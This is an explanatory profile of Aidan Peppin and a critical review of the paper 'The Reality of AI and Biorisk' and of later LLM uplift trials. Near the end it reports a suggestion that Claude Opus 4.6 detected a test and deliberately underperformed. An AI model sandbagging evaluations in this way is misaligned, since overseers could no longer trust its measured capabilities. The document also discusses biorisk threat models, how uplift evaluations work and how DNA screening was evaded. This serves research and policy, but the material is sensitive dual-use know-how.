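# Aidan Peppin on the evidence for AI biorisk and on AI policy at Cohere

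## Aidan Peppin's career and research on public attitudes to AI

Aidan Peppin is a social scientist who has worked on public attitudes to technology and on AI policy. He spent several years at the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent London body that researches how data and AI affect people and society. He then moved to Cohere For AI, the non-profit research lab of the Canadian AI company Cohere, and led its work on policy and responsible AI.

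In December 2024 he was the lead author of a paper on biorisk, the risk that a biological event, such as the release of a pathogen, harms people, animals or the environment. For the previous two years, governments and AI companies had treated AI-assisted biological attack as one of the technology's main dangers. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the published studies did not support that level of alarm about the models available at the time. Its thirteen authors included academics at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and Cambridge, but also employees of Cohere and Mistral AI, which build AI models and so had a stake in how governments regulate them.

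### Career

Peppin's first degree was in drama. He studied how stories about science and technology affect the way people see and design them, according to Lancaster University's notice for a lecture he gave, *DSI Wednesdays Lunch Time Talk* (2022). He then took a master's in sociology at the London School of Economics and worked at Wellcome, a global health charity, on the social and ethical questions that health data and AI raise.

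Peppin joined the Ada Lovelace Institute in August 2019. A 2020 conference profile, MyData's *Aidan Peppin*, gives his title as Researcher, and by May 2022 he was a Senior Researcher. An undated profile from Lloyd's Register Foundation, *Aidan Peppin, Public Participation & Research Lead, Ada Lovelace Institute*, gives his title as Public Participation and Research Lead. It probably dates from later in 2022, since it mentions a national poll then under way.

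Peppin moved to Cohere For AI between June 2023, when he still published under the institute's name, and December 2024, when the biorisk paper listed Cohere For AI as his affiliation. An undated event notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre at Cambridge, gives his full title at Cohere For AI as Policy & Responsible AI Lead. This is his latest documented role, and the last firm date for it is December 2024. The lab publishes open research and, according to the Edinburgh Futures Institute, works with outside researchers, including volunteers from 100 countries on a multilingual model named Aya. Cohere later renamed it Cohere Labs. Sara Hooker, who co-authored the biorisk paper and headed the lab at the time, has since left, BetaKit reports in *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs*.

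### The Citizens' Biometrics Council

In 2019 the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a moratorium on facial recognition and surveyed the UK public about it. Most respondents wanted tighter limits. Such a survey gives little idea of why people hold their opinions, or what they would advise after studying the subject. So the institute set up a Citizens' Biometrics Council to consider technologies that identify people by their faces, voices, fingerprints and other bodily features. Peppin led the work and wrote the final report, *The Citizens' Biometrics Council* (2021), with contributions from his colleagues Reema Patel and Imogen Parker.

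Fifty people from around Bristol and Manchester took part in 60 hours of workshops between February and October 2020. A recruitment agency picked them for variety in age, ethnicity, disability, income, attitudes to data and several other respects. They read evidence, questioned police strategists, regulators, technology companies and civil liberties campaigners, and debated among themselves. When the pandemic stopped in-person meetings, the Bristol group had finished two of its three weekends and the Manchester group one, so the remaining sessions took place on Zoom. Three smaller groups, for people from ethnic minorities, LGBTQI+ people and disabled people, met before the main workshops to say what the Council should discuss, and again afterwards to comment on the results.

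Small groups of members wrote their own recommendations without being asked to agree, and Peppin printed them in the members' words, including the contradictions. One group wanted biometric systems to be 99% accurate for police use and at least 95% accurate elsewhere; another wanted 100%. The members had mixed views on crime prevention. Cameras watching a crowd outside a railway station seemed acceptable to them, but cameras worn by officers did not, because of their unequal effect on Black people and other minorities.

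Members agreed more about oversight. They wanted new legislation, with no large-scale use of biometrics until it was in place. They also wanted an independent body with the power to punish companies that broke the rules, and several recommendations gave members of the public a role in writing those rules. When Peppin turned this into policy, he suggested giving the powers to an existing commissioner instead, because a new regulator might add to the confusion.

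The fifty participants were not a statistical sample, and Peppin did not present them as one. The institute that ran the exercise had already taken a public position on facial recognition, and it also prepared the evidence and speakers. But it put an officer of the Metropolitan Police and an executive of Yoti, an identity-checking company, on the group that oversaw the process, and it hired an outside evaluator. The recommendations are good evidence of what ordinary people may ask for once they know the subject, but they only weakly indicate how many people in the country would ask for it.

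In late 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces UK data protection law, presented its plans for biometric guidance to 30 representatives of the Council, according to Biometric Update's *UK citizens biometrics council says ICO guidance is a step*. The representatives saw progress but doubted that enforcement would work. In a statement in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the Public* (2023), the regulator said the Council's members had helped it frame what the law expects of organisations.

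### The national survey

The Ada Lovelace Institute worked with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, to find out how common various views of AI were. In November 2022 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of more than 4,000 adults in Britain, and they published the results as *How do people feel about AI?* (2023). They used a random probability sample, meaning that they chose whom to approach by chance, because a panel of online volunteers may well be more at ease with technology than other people. The Lloyd's Register Foundation profile describes Peppin as conducting this poll, and a set of slides on the project by Modhvadia, Sippy and colleagues, also titled *How do people feel about AI?*, lists him in the acknowledgements.

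The researchers asked about 17 specific uses of AI rather than AI in general, and answers differed widely between uses. Tarran (2023) reports in *How do people feel about AI?* that people were broadly positive about AI in healthcare and border security but worried about relying on it too much and about not knowing who would answer for mistakes. According to UKAuthority's *Public sees benefits but supports regulation of AI*, 93% knew that phones use AI to recognise their owner's face, but only 19% knew of its use in assessing who qualifies for welfare benefits. The public knew least about this use, even though a welfare decision can cost someone their income.

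More than 60% of respondents wanted laws and regulations to guide the use of AI. The second wave surveyed 3,513 UK residents in November 2024, and 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the first wave (Ada Lovelace Institute, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 2025).

### Why AI companies rarely involve the public

While that first survey was in the field, Peppin was helping to interview people inside AI companies. Several of these companies had begun to talk about "democratising" AI, and in May 2023 OpenAI invited proposals for a democratic process to decide what rules its systems should follow. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) looked at what the companies were doing in practice. Peppin was the second of four authors. Lara Groves led the interviews, with support from him and Jenny Brennan. The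 remaining author, Andrew Strait, later worked with Peppin on the biorisk paper.

The team held hour-long interviews with twelve people between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine worked at commercial AI labs, from start-ups to very large firms, and three were outside experts on public participation. The interviewees liked the idea of involving the public, some because they felt a moral obligation and others because they thought it would lead to better products and so more profit. Most could name methods they had heard of, but few could describe a project of their own. When companies consulted outsiders, they usually chose experts.

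One reason was that good participation takes time, money and skills that many technical staff do not have, and managers find its value hard to measure. Another was that often no team was responsible for it, and someone who took it on could end up working against the direction of the company. Several interviewees worried about exploiting the people they consulted. One recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Companies also had little reason to publish what they learned, since a rival might use it or a journalist might criticise it.

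Asking the public about general-purpose AI is harder than asking about a specific use, such as a face scanner at the gym, because a model that writes essays, computer code and medical summaries has no single use to judge. One interviewee had brought members of the public together to discuss AI models in broad terms, but the conversation lacked focus and the company did not find it useful.

Groves and colleagues acknowledge that twelve interviews is a small sample. They sent 47 personal invitations, could not cover every major lab, and spoke only to people in North America and Europe. Many of the interviewees already cared about participation, which if anything strengthens the main finding, because even they struggled to name examples and their less interested colleagues would probably have named fewer. However, the researchers could not rule out that interviewees knew of projects and kept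 quiet for commercial reasons.

The paper also ranks methods in a way that is awkward for Peppin's other work. It uses the "ladder of participation", which the planning theorist Sherry Arnstein devised in 1969 to rank methods by how much power they give the public. The paper puts surveys at the bottom, under "non-participation", which means the national survey gave the public no power on that scale. Citizens' juries, which resemble the Biometrics Council, are near the top, under "citizen power". The Council arguably had less power than this ranking suggests, since no authority had to act on its recommendations.

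### Whose experience counts

Peppin wrote in the abstract for his 2022 Lancaster lecture that data and AI systems increasingly affect people who have little say in how others design, use and govern them, and that trust suffers when the results are harmful or unwelcome. In his research at the institute, he asks policymakers to treat those people's experience as evidence, alongside the opinions of engineers and lawyers. The Council went further and asked for a share in the decisions, and one of its recommendations was that neither business nor government should lead the writing of biometrics law. An interviewee in *Going public* similarly argued that the public should have a say over training data, because people who posted pictures online in 2007 could not have known that a company would build a model from them.

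Groves and colleagues wanted company executives to fund experiments in the open and regulators to give firms a reason to take part. Two of their interviewees pointed to the US approval process for medical devices, which requires companies to involve patients. The longer version for policymakers, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (2023), only suggested further trials, standards and research, and made no specific policy recommendations.

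The UK government invited governments, AI companies and research experts to its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What do the public think about AI?* (2023) again argued that such discussions must include the people AI affects. Biological risk, one of the summit's subjects, is a different kind of problem from face scanning. The public can judge whether a use of AI is acceptable to them, but finding out whether a chatbot would help someone make a pathogen requires experiments.

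### The biorisk debate of 2023 and 2024

By then, as Peppin and colleagues recount, biological risk had entered law and policy. A 2023 White House order named biological threats as a focus for testing AI models. It also set a lower compute threshold (the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model) for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The European Union's AI Act mentioned biological risks among the "systemic" dangers of general-purpose models. New government AI Safety Institutes in the US and the UK were developing tests, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were running their own.

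A threat model describes who could cause harm, by what steps, and where AI would help them. Most of the published work on AI biorisk has dealt with two threat models. In one, a would-be attacker gets information and help with planning from a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained mainly on text and can answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. In the other, the attacker designs a toxin or a more dangerous pathogen with a biological tool (BT), an AI model trained on biological data such as protein or DNA sequences. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a well-known BT with an ordinary scientific purpose.

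Uplift is how much an AI model improves a person's ability to do a task. Marginal risk is the risk the model adds beyond what existing tools, such as the internet, already make possible. Suppose a town library buys a book on picking locks. The book's marginal risk is the burglaries that would not have happened without it. If everyone in town can already watch the same instructions on a phone, that risk is very small, even if a burglar borrows the book.

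The biorisk chain is the sequence of stages that an attack requires. Someone has to form a harmful intention, turn it into a biological idea, and turn that idea into data, such as the genome of a pathogen. They then have to make a living organism from the data, grow and test it, and release it where it will do harm. A model's uplift can differ between stages. For example, it might help a person a great deal with reading about a pathogen but not at all with growing one.

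## The argument of "The Reality of AI and Biorisk"

Peppin and colleagues ask whether the threat models in the published research are sound and whether the methods for testing them are robust. They find that the studies are new, often speculative and sometimes vague about method. They conclude that the popular alarm is unsupported and that the LLMs and biological tools then available posed no immediate risk. The second conclusion is stronger than the first, and weak studies can leave a fear unsupported without doing much to show that the danger is absent.

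Peppin, Nick Frosst and Sara Hooker of Cohere and Marie Pellat of Mistral AI were the only authors employed by companies. Two others worked at the Ada Lovelace Institute and one at Ashoka University in India. The paper covers only the threat models for large language models and AI-enabled biological tools, which people in AI policy discuss most.

### Four studies of chatbots

The marginal risk from LLMs depends on whether a person with the internet and an LLM does better than a person with the internet alone. Peppin and colleagues found four studies relevant to this question.

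*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-hour exercise in an MIT course. Three groups of three or four people with no background in the life sciences asked several chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate pathogens and gave advice on obtaining them, mostly without resistance. Soice and colleagues concluded that LLMs would make such pathogens widely accessible once scientists had credibly identified them. Peppin and colleagues left out that condition when they quoted the sentence, which makes it sound more alarming. Every group had chatbots, so the exercise doesn't measure marginal risk, and Soice and colleagues described it as a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous experiment.

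RAND, a US policy research organisation, provided the missing comparison. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported a red-team exercise, in which people play the part of attackers. Forty-five people formed 15 teams of three. The main comparison used 12 of these teams, each of which planned an attack in one of four fictional scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two LLMs. They had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. Four biology specialists and four security specialists scored the plans on a nine-point scale, and the researchers combined the scores into one measure of viability.

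The teams with an LLM averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, so if LLMs made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only when the p-value is below 0.05. No plan was good enough to serve as the basis for an effective attack.

One of the two LLMs refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google, so the result partly reflects the model's safeguards and not only its knowledge. Mouton and colleagues also ran three extra teams. The best of the 15 plans came from a team with a lot of LLM experience but no background in biology. The researchers attributed its success to careful reading of academic papers, but the plan also skipped the panel discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Two teams with little experience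 of either biology or LLMs came last and third from last, even though they had an LLM. A team's make-up seemed to matter more than whether it had an LLM.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger test, with 100 people working alone. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each half, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to use only the internet and gave the other 25 its GPT-4 model as well. The experts who got GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone wrote answers to five research tasks covering the stages from idea to release. Specialists from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, marked the answers out of ten without knowing who had used the model.

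Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the gains were 0.25 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant by the test OpenAI used.

The last of the four is a short passage in the model card for Claude 3, the document in which Anthropic describes the model and its tests. Anthropic compared people who used the model with people who used Google. When the model had no safeguards, Anthropic found "what we believe is a minor uplift in accuracy", and people finished faster. With safeguards, neither accuracy nor speed changed. The uplift was below the 25% gain that Anthropic had set as a trigger for closer review. The passage does not report the number of participants or a significance test.

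From these studies, Peppin and colleagues conclude that publicly available LLMs did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with the internet. They acknowledge that the samples were small, that the reporting was incomplete, and that Gryphon Scientific was involved in three of the four studies. They are less careful in the caption to their table of results, where they describe every study with an internet comparison as finding a non-significant increase in risk. The table lists the statistical significance for Claude 3 as unclear, and the RAND study found no increase, since its teams with LLMs did slightly worse than those without.

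### What a non-significant result can show

A non-significant result may mean that an LLM makes no difference, or that the experiment was too small to detect one.

Suppose researchers give 25 people the internet and another 25 the internet plus an LLM, then mark everyone's work. Suppose also that the marks have a standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around the average, of 1. The average mark of 25 people then varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1/√25 = 0.2, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.283. The observed difference must exceed about 1.96 × 0.283 ≈ 0.55 to count as statistically significant.

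If the LLM's true effect is exactly 0.55, chance will push the observed difference below that threshold half the time, and the researchers will miss a real effect. A reliable test is usually expected to detect a real effect four times in five, which here requires a true effect of about (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.283 ≈ 0.79. An effect that large would lift an average person above almost four-fifths of the comparison group. The experiment would miss an effect of 0.5 about six times in ten, and detecting it reliably would take more than 60 people in each group.

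OpenAI had 25 people in each group and acknowledged that it could detect only very large effects. How its results compare with the 0.8 in this example depends on how widely the marks were spread:

| Gain with GPT-4, in points out of ten | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Smallest gain reliably detectable if the standard deviation was 1 point | 0.8 | 0.8 |
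| Smallest gain reliably detectable if it was 2 points | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Under the first assumption, the experts' gains are only just detectable, and under the second they are far too small to detect. The students' gains are too small to detect under either assumption.

OpenAI also applied a stricter test than the one in the example. A researcher who runs twenty tests can expect about one false alarm, so OpenAI used a standard correction that requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests rises. It conceded in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if tested alone. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, argued that it should have been tested alone, because whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate was the study's main question.

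This is a good objection, but some of Marcus's other points are weaker. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score, against one of the 25 without it, and Marcus called that a fourfold increase. But with only five high scores in total, the GPT-4 group would get four or more of them by chance about one time in six. The experts with GPT-4 also did better on all five tasks, which Marcus compared to five coin flips landing the same way. Unlike coin flips, those results are not independent, because the same people did all five tasks.

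The RAND test had even less statistical power. Peppin and colleagues list its sample size as 45, but each team produced one plan, so the main comparison set four scores against eight. The published scores give a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from about 1.2 points worse with an LLM to 0.8 points better. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noted that the same differences in either study could have been statistically significant with many more participants.

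Peppin and colleagues were right that nobody had demonstrated a meaningful uplift. However, the experiments do not rule one out, and OpenAI's figures for experts suggest there may have been one. OpenAI thought that the unrestricted version of GPT-4 might help experts find information about biological threats. It also observed that the usual statistical methods are designed to avoid false alarms, while in this field a missed danger could do far more harm than a false alarm.

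### The rest of the biorisk chain

Peppin and colleagues also make an argument that depends much less on these statistics. Getting information is an early stage in the biorisk chain. An attacker still needs materials, equipment, a laboratory and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to convey in writing. The paper cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and the access to materials. An attack may therefore remain unlikely even if LLMs make information much easier to get.

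A fair amount of evidence supports this. OpenAI's researchers found more dangerous material online than they had expected. Since bioterrorism is still rare, they thought the bottleneck was more likely to be laboratory access or expertise. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which only 36 involved a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero. MITRE (2024), a US non-profit that does research for the government, expected a lack of tacit knowledge, equipment and supplies to hold back most people who try to use AI in biotechnology. Batalis, in *AI and Biorisk*, found that beginners can easily learn the science from free sources but would still need hands-on practice.

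However, a low risk can still rise. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five would-be attackers can produce a workable plan, and that one in 1,000 of those can carry out the remaining steps. Then one in 5,000 succeeds. If an LLM doubles the share with a workable plan, one in 2,500 succeeds. An attack remains very unlikely, as Peppin and colleagues say, but it is twice as likely, which could matter a great deal if the harm is on the scale of a pandemic. The number of attempts could also change. Batalis points out that the mere belief that chatbots make such weapons easier to develop might attract people who had assumed they were out of reach.

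Soice and colleagues doubted that a lack of skill would stop everyone, because an attacker could try to hire others to do the work. They recommended that DNA suppliers and contract laboratories screen what customers order and send.

Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiment on whether information from an LLM helps people with the later stages. Their argument about the chain is plausible and fits the historical record, but nobody had yet tested it by having a novice attempt laboratory work with an LLM's help.

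### Biological tools

No uplift experiments like those on LLMs existed for BTs, so Peppin and colleagues reason from how the tools perform in ordinary science. Drug researchers, for example, use protein shapes to simulate how a molecule will fit a protein, and several teams have found that AlphaFold's predictions work less well for this than shapes measured by experiment. AlphaFold relies on patterns in its training data and does not account for conditions such as temperature and acidity. More generally, Batalis argues that biological systems behave differently in a test tube, a cell and a whole animal, so a model trained on data from one may fail on another.

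Data is another limit on BTs. Biological data is expensive to produce, and much of it is privately owned. Developers can also leave out data about dangerous agents. Peppin and colleagues therefore expect BTs to improve more slowly and less evenly than other kinds of AI. They admit that uneven progress makes it harder to predict when a dangerous ability will appear.

BTs also require expertise. A user has to choose the right tool, set it up, judge its output and make the result in a laboratory. In 2023, Batalis thought novices were unlikely to manage this. Peppin and colleagues infer that the risk comes mainly from states and other sophisticated users, which leaves fewer people to monitor. The work is hard even for these users, and the paper quotes scientists from the Soviet weapons programme on how complicated it was to produce a new strain of bacteria.

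This is a reasonable account of who could misuse a BT, but it is less reassuring about how much harm they could do. A few skilled people may be more dangerous than many novices, and Batalis expected experts to benefit from BTs at every phase of design and testing. A tool that falls short of drug designers' hopes might still save skilled attackers time.

Peppin and colleagues also include a table of the skills and resources needed to make various kinds of pathogen, and write in its caption that BTs do not overcome these barriers. They adapted the table from a 2018 US National Academies report, published three years before the AlphaFold paper they discuss. The table describes the barriers but cannot show how newer tools affect them.

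### Recommendations

Peppin and colleagues make three recommendations:

1. Researchers should study the whole biorisk chain, with help from specialists in biology and risk management, instead of testing only what a model knows about biology.
2. They should concentrate on models built for biology, meaning BTs and LLMs with special training for tasks in the chain, and not on every general-purpose model.
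3. Policy should aim at more precise threat models and better experiments, with clear controls and realistic conditions, before anyone relies on tests or makes them compulsory.

The first and third follow directly from the gaps in the evidence. The second is harder to justify from the four studies in the paper, which all tested general-purpose LLMs. The largest gains OpenAI measured were among experts who used one. Peppin and colleagues cite research in which general models struggled to outperform specialised ones, but that does not show which kind would help an attacker more. They also doubt that compute thresholds can identify the dangerous models.

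"The Reality of AI and Biorisk" warns against reading it as a dismissal of the risk, which it says would be "irresponsible". It describes biological harm from AI as "a future risk rather than an immediate threat" and says each new generation of models needs a fresh assessment.

### The 2025 conference version

Both versions of the paper also briefly consider whether an LLM might help an attacker with laboratory work, for instance by helping to find out why an experiment went wrong. This matters to the argument about the chain because a model that could do it well would supply some of the tacit knowledge that Peppin and colleagues count as a barrier.

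In the preprint, Peppin and colleagues discussed o1, an OpenAI model designed to reason through problems step by step. OpenAI had reported that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but judged the risk from two early versions to be limited because they could not replace hands-on laboratory skills.

In the version published at the FAccT conference in June 2025, Peppin and colleagues replaced o1 with two newer systems. One was deep research, an OpenAI system that searches the web and writes reports. According to the paper, OpenAI found that deep research could give experts the same kind of planning help, and rated the risk as medium on its own scale. The other was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic said was beginning to match or exceed human performance on several biology benchmarks, though the company added that such scores might not carry over to the real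 world. Peppin and colleagues also cited a new benchmark for troubleshooting laboratory protocols, and acknowledged that the newer models had raised questions about whether the companies were approaching their own risk limits.

The paper's conclusion and its table of studies stayed the same. The newest model in the table was Claude 3, by then more than a year old. The text no longer included o1 or OpenAI's statement that its models could not replace laboratory skills, and Anthropic's caveat about benchmark scores is less reassuring than that statement. Others were more worried in 2025. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards as a precaution, and Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that existing models could already guide a motivated user.

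## Critics of the paper and the evidence since 2024

"The Reality of AI and Biorisk" seems to have drawn few direct responses. One is *how to solve ai biosecurity*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. It quotes the paper's conclusion that current models posed no immediate risk, then lists what changed within months. By April 2025 OpenAI thought its models were approaching its "high" risk level. In May Anthropic reported that people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high in a weapons-planning exercise as people without it.

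The essay argues that Peppin and colleagues' conclusion went out of date, a possibility they had allowed for, but it does not dispute how they read the studies they had. Most later research is relevant to the paper's claims but does not discuss the paper.

### The case for precaution

One argument against waiting for the experiments that Peppin and colleagues wanted is that the results will always come late. The largest laboratory trial so far began in June 2025, and its results came out in February 2026, after AI companies had released newer models.

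The most decisive evidence of AI biorisk would be actual harm. Richard Moulange, who worked on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in January 2026 that "empirical evidence means there's been an event". The next best evidence, on attempts that governments have foiled, is classified.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains why the company gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards. Anthropic regards a biological attack as unlikely but unusually severe, because a virus can spread far beyond its first target. Cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have made materials easier to get. Unlike a website, a chatbot can also help someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar process.

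In Anthropic's tests, Claude also went from below expert level to above it within a year on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about what has gone wrong in laboratory experiments. In a planning exercise, people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon, and those with Claude made far fewer critical mistakes than those with only the internet. Anthropic said it could no longer confidently rule out that the model was dangerous, though it did not conclude that it was. This reverses the burden of proof in the paper, which examined whether anyone had shown that models raise the risk.

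OpenAI moved the same way. It had rated deep research a medium risk, but in July 2025, a month after the conference version of the paper appeared, it announced in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat its new web-browsing agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability. Moulange told 80,000 Hours that there had never been definitive evidence either way for such decisions.

He put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1% to 2% and expected the risk to grow. Even if it stayed at 1% a year, the chance over a decade would be almost 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The annual figure is one person's estimate, and Moulange advised averaging the views of many experts. But anyone who accepts a similar figure has a good reason to act before the studies are finished.

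Precaution does have downsides, and many of them fall on researchers. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed requests on some topics to a less capable model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that two months later the company cut its biology blocks by about 85% because they were catching too many harmless requests, but kept them for areas such as virology and toxicology. The episode shows that the first version was too strict, but a company can loosen a filter within two months, whereas nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

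### Novices in a laboratory

In 2025, Anthropic described a pilot laboratory trial it had run the year before with only eight people and fairly basic tasks. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, so the company suspected that tacit knowledge was less of a barrier than many people thought. According to a comparison of studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), another pilot's results tended to favour AI, but with five people in each group it was too small to be conclusive.

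Active Site, a US non-profit, ran the first large trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

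The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone, without instruction, on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their work did not know who had used an LLM. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the study and advised on its design but did not control it.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with LLMs managed it, and five without.

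| Outcome | Internet and LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. The main result is null, but it is weak because there were only nine successes in total. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with LLM access cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

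People with LLMs showed signs of partial progress. They finished the cell culture task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues devised an analysis that pooled all five tasks. From it, they estimated that an LLM makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect.

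Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and LLM users thought less of their models at the end than near the beginning. Some of this may reflect how they used the models, since 40% never uploaded a picture for the model to examine.

The trial also complicates the argument about tacit knowledge. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded. Far fewer people assembled DNA correctly, and the LLMs often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for that task. That is partly a failure of information, which a better model could correct. But a real attacker would have a harder time than the participants did, because the trial supplied a working laboratory and its materials, simplified some of the tasks and never required anyone to join them into one process.

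### Novices at a computer

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect on work that people can do at a computer. The researchers were mainly from Scale AI, a company that supplies data for AI training, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. The paper cites Peppin and colleagues only in passing.

They studied two groups of biology novices. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with LLMs and tasks without. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding and problem-solving tasks, usually one each, either with LLMs or without. The study used eight sets of tasks, and the longest allowed up to 13 hours.

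LLMs raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer. Accuracy rose about three and a half times. That is still a large gain, although novices with LLMs got most answers wrong.

Novices using LLMs scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 5% for novices without LLMs and 22% for experts using the internet. They beat the experts on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. LLMs alone often outscored the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models. About 90% of LLM users showed no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards.

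The study's weaknesses include that all the written and multiple-choice results come from ten people, who knew when they were working without an LLM. Most were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for right answers. Zhang and colleagues reasonably say this gave the participants little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to persist with hard questions unaided. Still, poor motivation alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

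Both February results can be true, because a task at a computer ends with the right answer, while in a laboratory someone still has to act on that answer for days or weeks and notice when something goes wrong. The internet group in the laboratory also had eight weeks, unlimited attempts and plenty of videos, so it had time to find much of what an LLM could have told them on the first day.

One result from Zhang and colleagues fits this explanation. When they gave both groups the most important research paper for a long virology task, the LLM users did no better than the other group, scoring 0.53 against 0.58. This result is not conclusive, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions. The two studies also differ less than their headline results suggest, since the laboratory trial could not rule out a doubling of success. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*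 (2026), a review that compares them, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

Together, the studies support the paper's argument that information is only one part of the biorisk chain. They count against its other main claim about LLMs, that the models add little to what people can already find on the internet. That may have been true of the models of 2023, but it was no longer true of those in use by mid-2025.

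### Skilled users

Moulange thinks researchers have concentrated too much on novices, perhaps because undergraduates are cheap and easy to recruit. A month before the two February studies appeared, he told 80,000 Hours that a complete beginner will probably fail even with good advice, and that a large state weapons programme may not need any. He argued that the people in between have the most to gain, just as software engineers get more out of an AI coding tool than people who have never programmed.

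The evidence for this comes mostly from Anthropic's own trials with people with doctoral-level training. According to Moulange, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them no advantage, Claude Opus 4 gave them some, and with Claude Opus 4.5 they came very close to the company's danger threshold. The trials are small, however, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes a dip with Claude Opus 4.6. It suggests that the model may have detected the test and deliberately underperformed.

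In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had caught several scientists and state-backed research groups using Claude for potentially dangerous biology, according to *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026). These cases show that skilled people want AI's help with such work, but without a comparison they can't show how much Claude helped. They also make it harder to justify testing mainly on beginners.

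### Biological tools

Later evidence has undermined the paper's doubts about how well biological tools perform. In September 2025 scientists reported using Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute in the US, to design whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Many of the designs worked in the laboratory. Moulange told 80,000 Hours that the most unusual one differed by about 7% from anything known in nature, and that the new viruses outperformed the best natural ones.

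He also called this a very narrow area of biology. Bacteriophages do not infect people, and specialists did the work. The result shows that an AI model can design a small working virus, which goes well beyond predicting a protein's shape, but not that anyone could do the same with a virus that infects humans.

Moulange also cites a Microsoft study in which DNA suppliers' screening failed to recognise AI-redesigned versions of a known toxin. The researchers never made these proteins, for legal and ethical reasons, so the evidence that the redesigned versions would work is a computer prediction.

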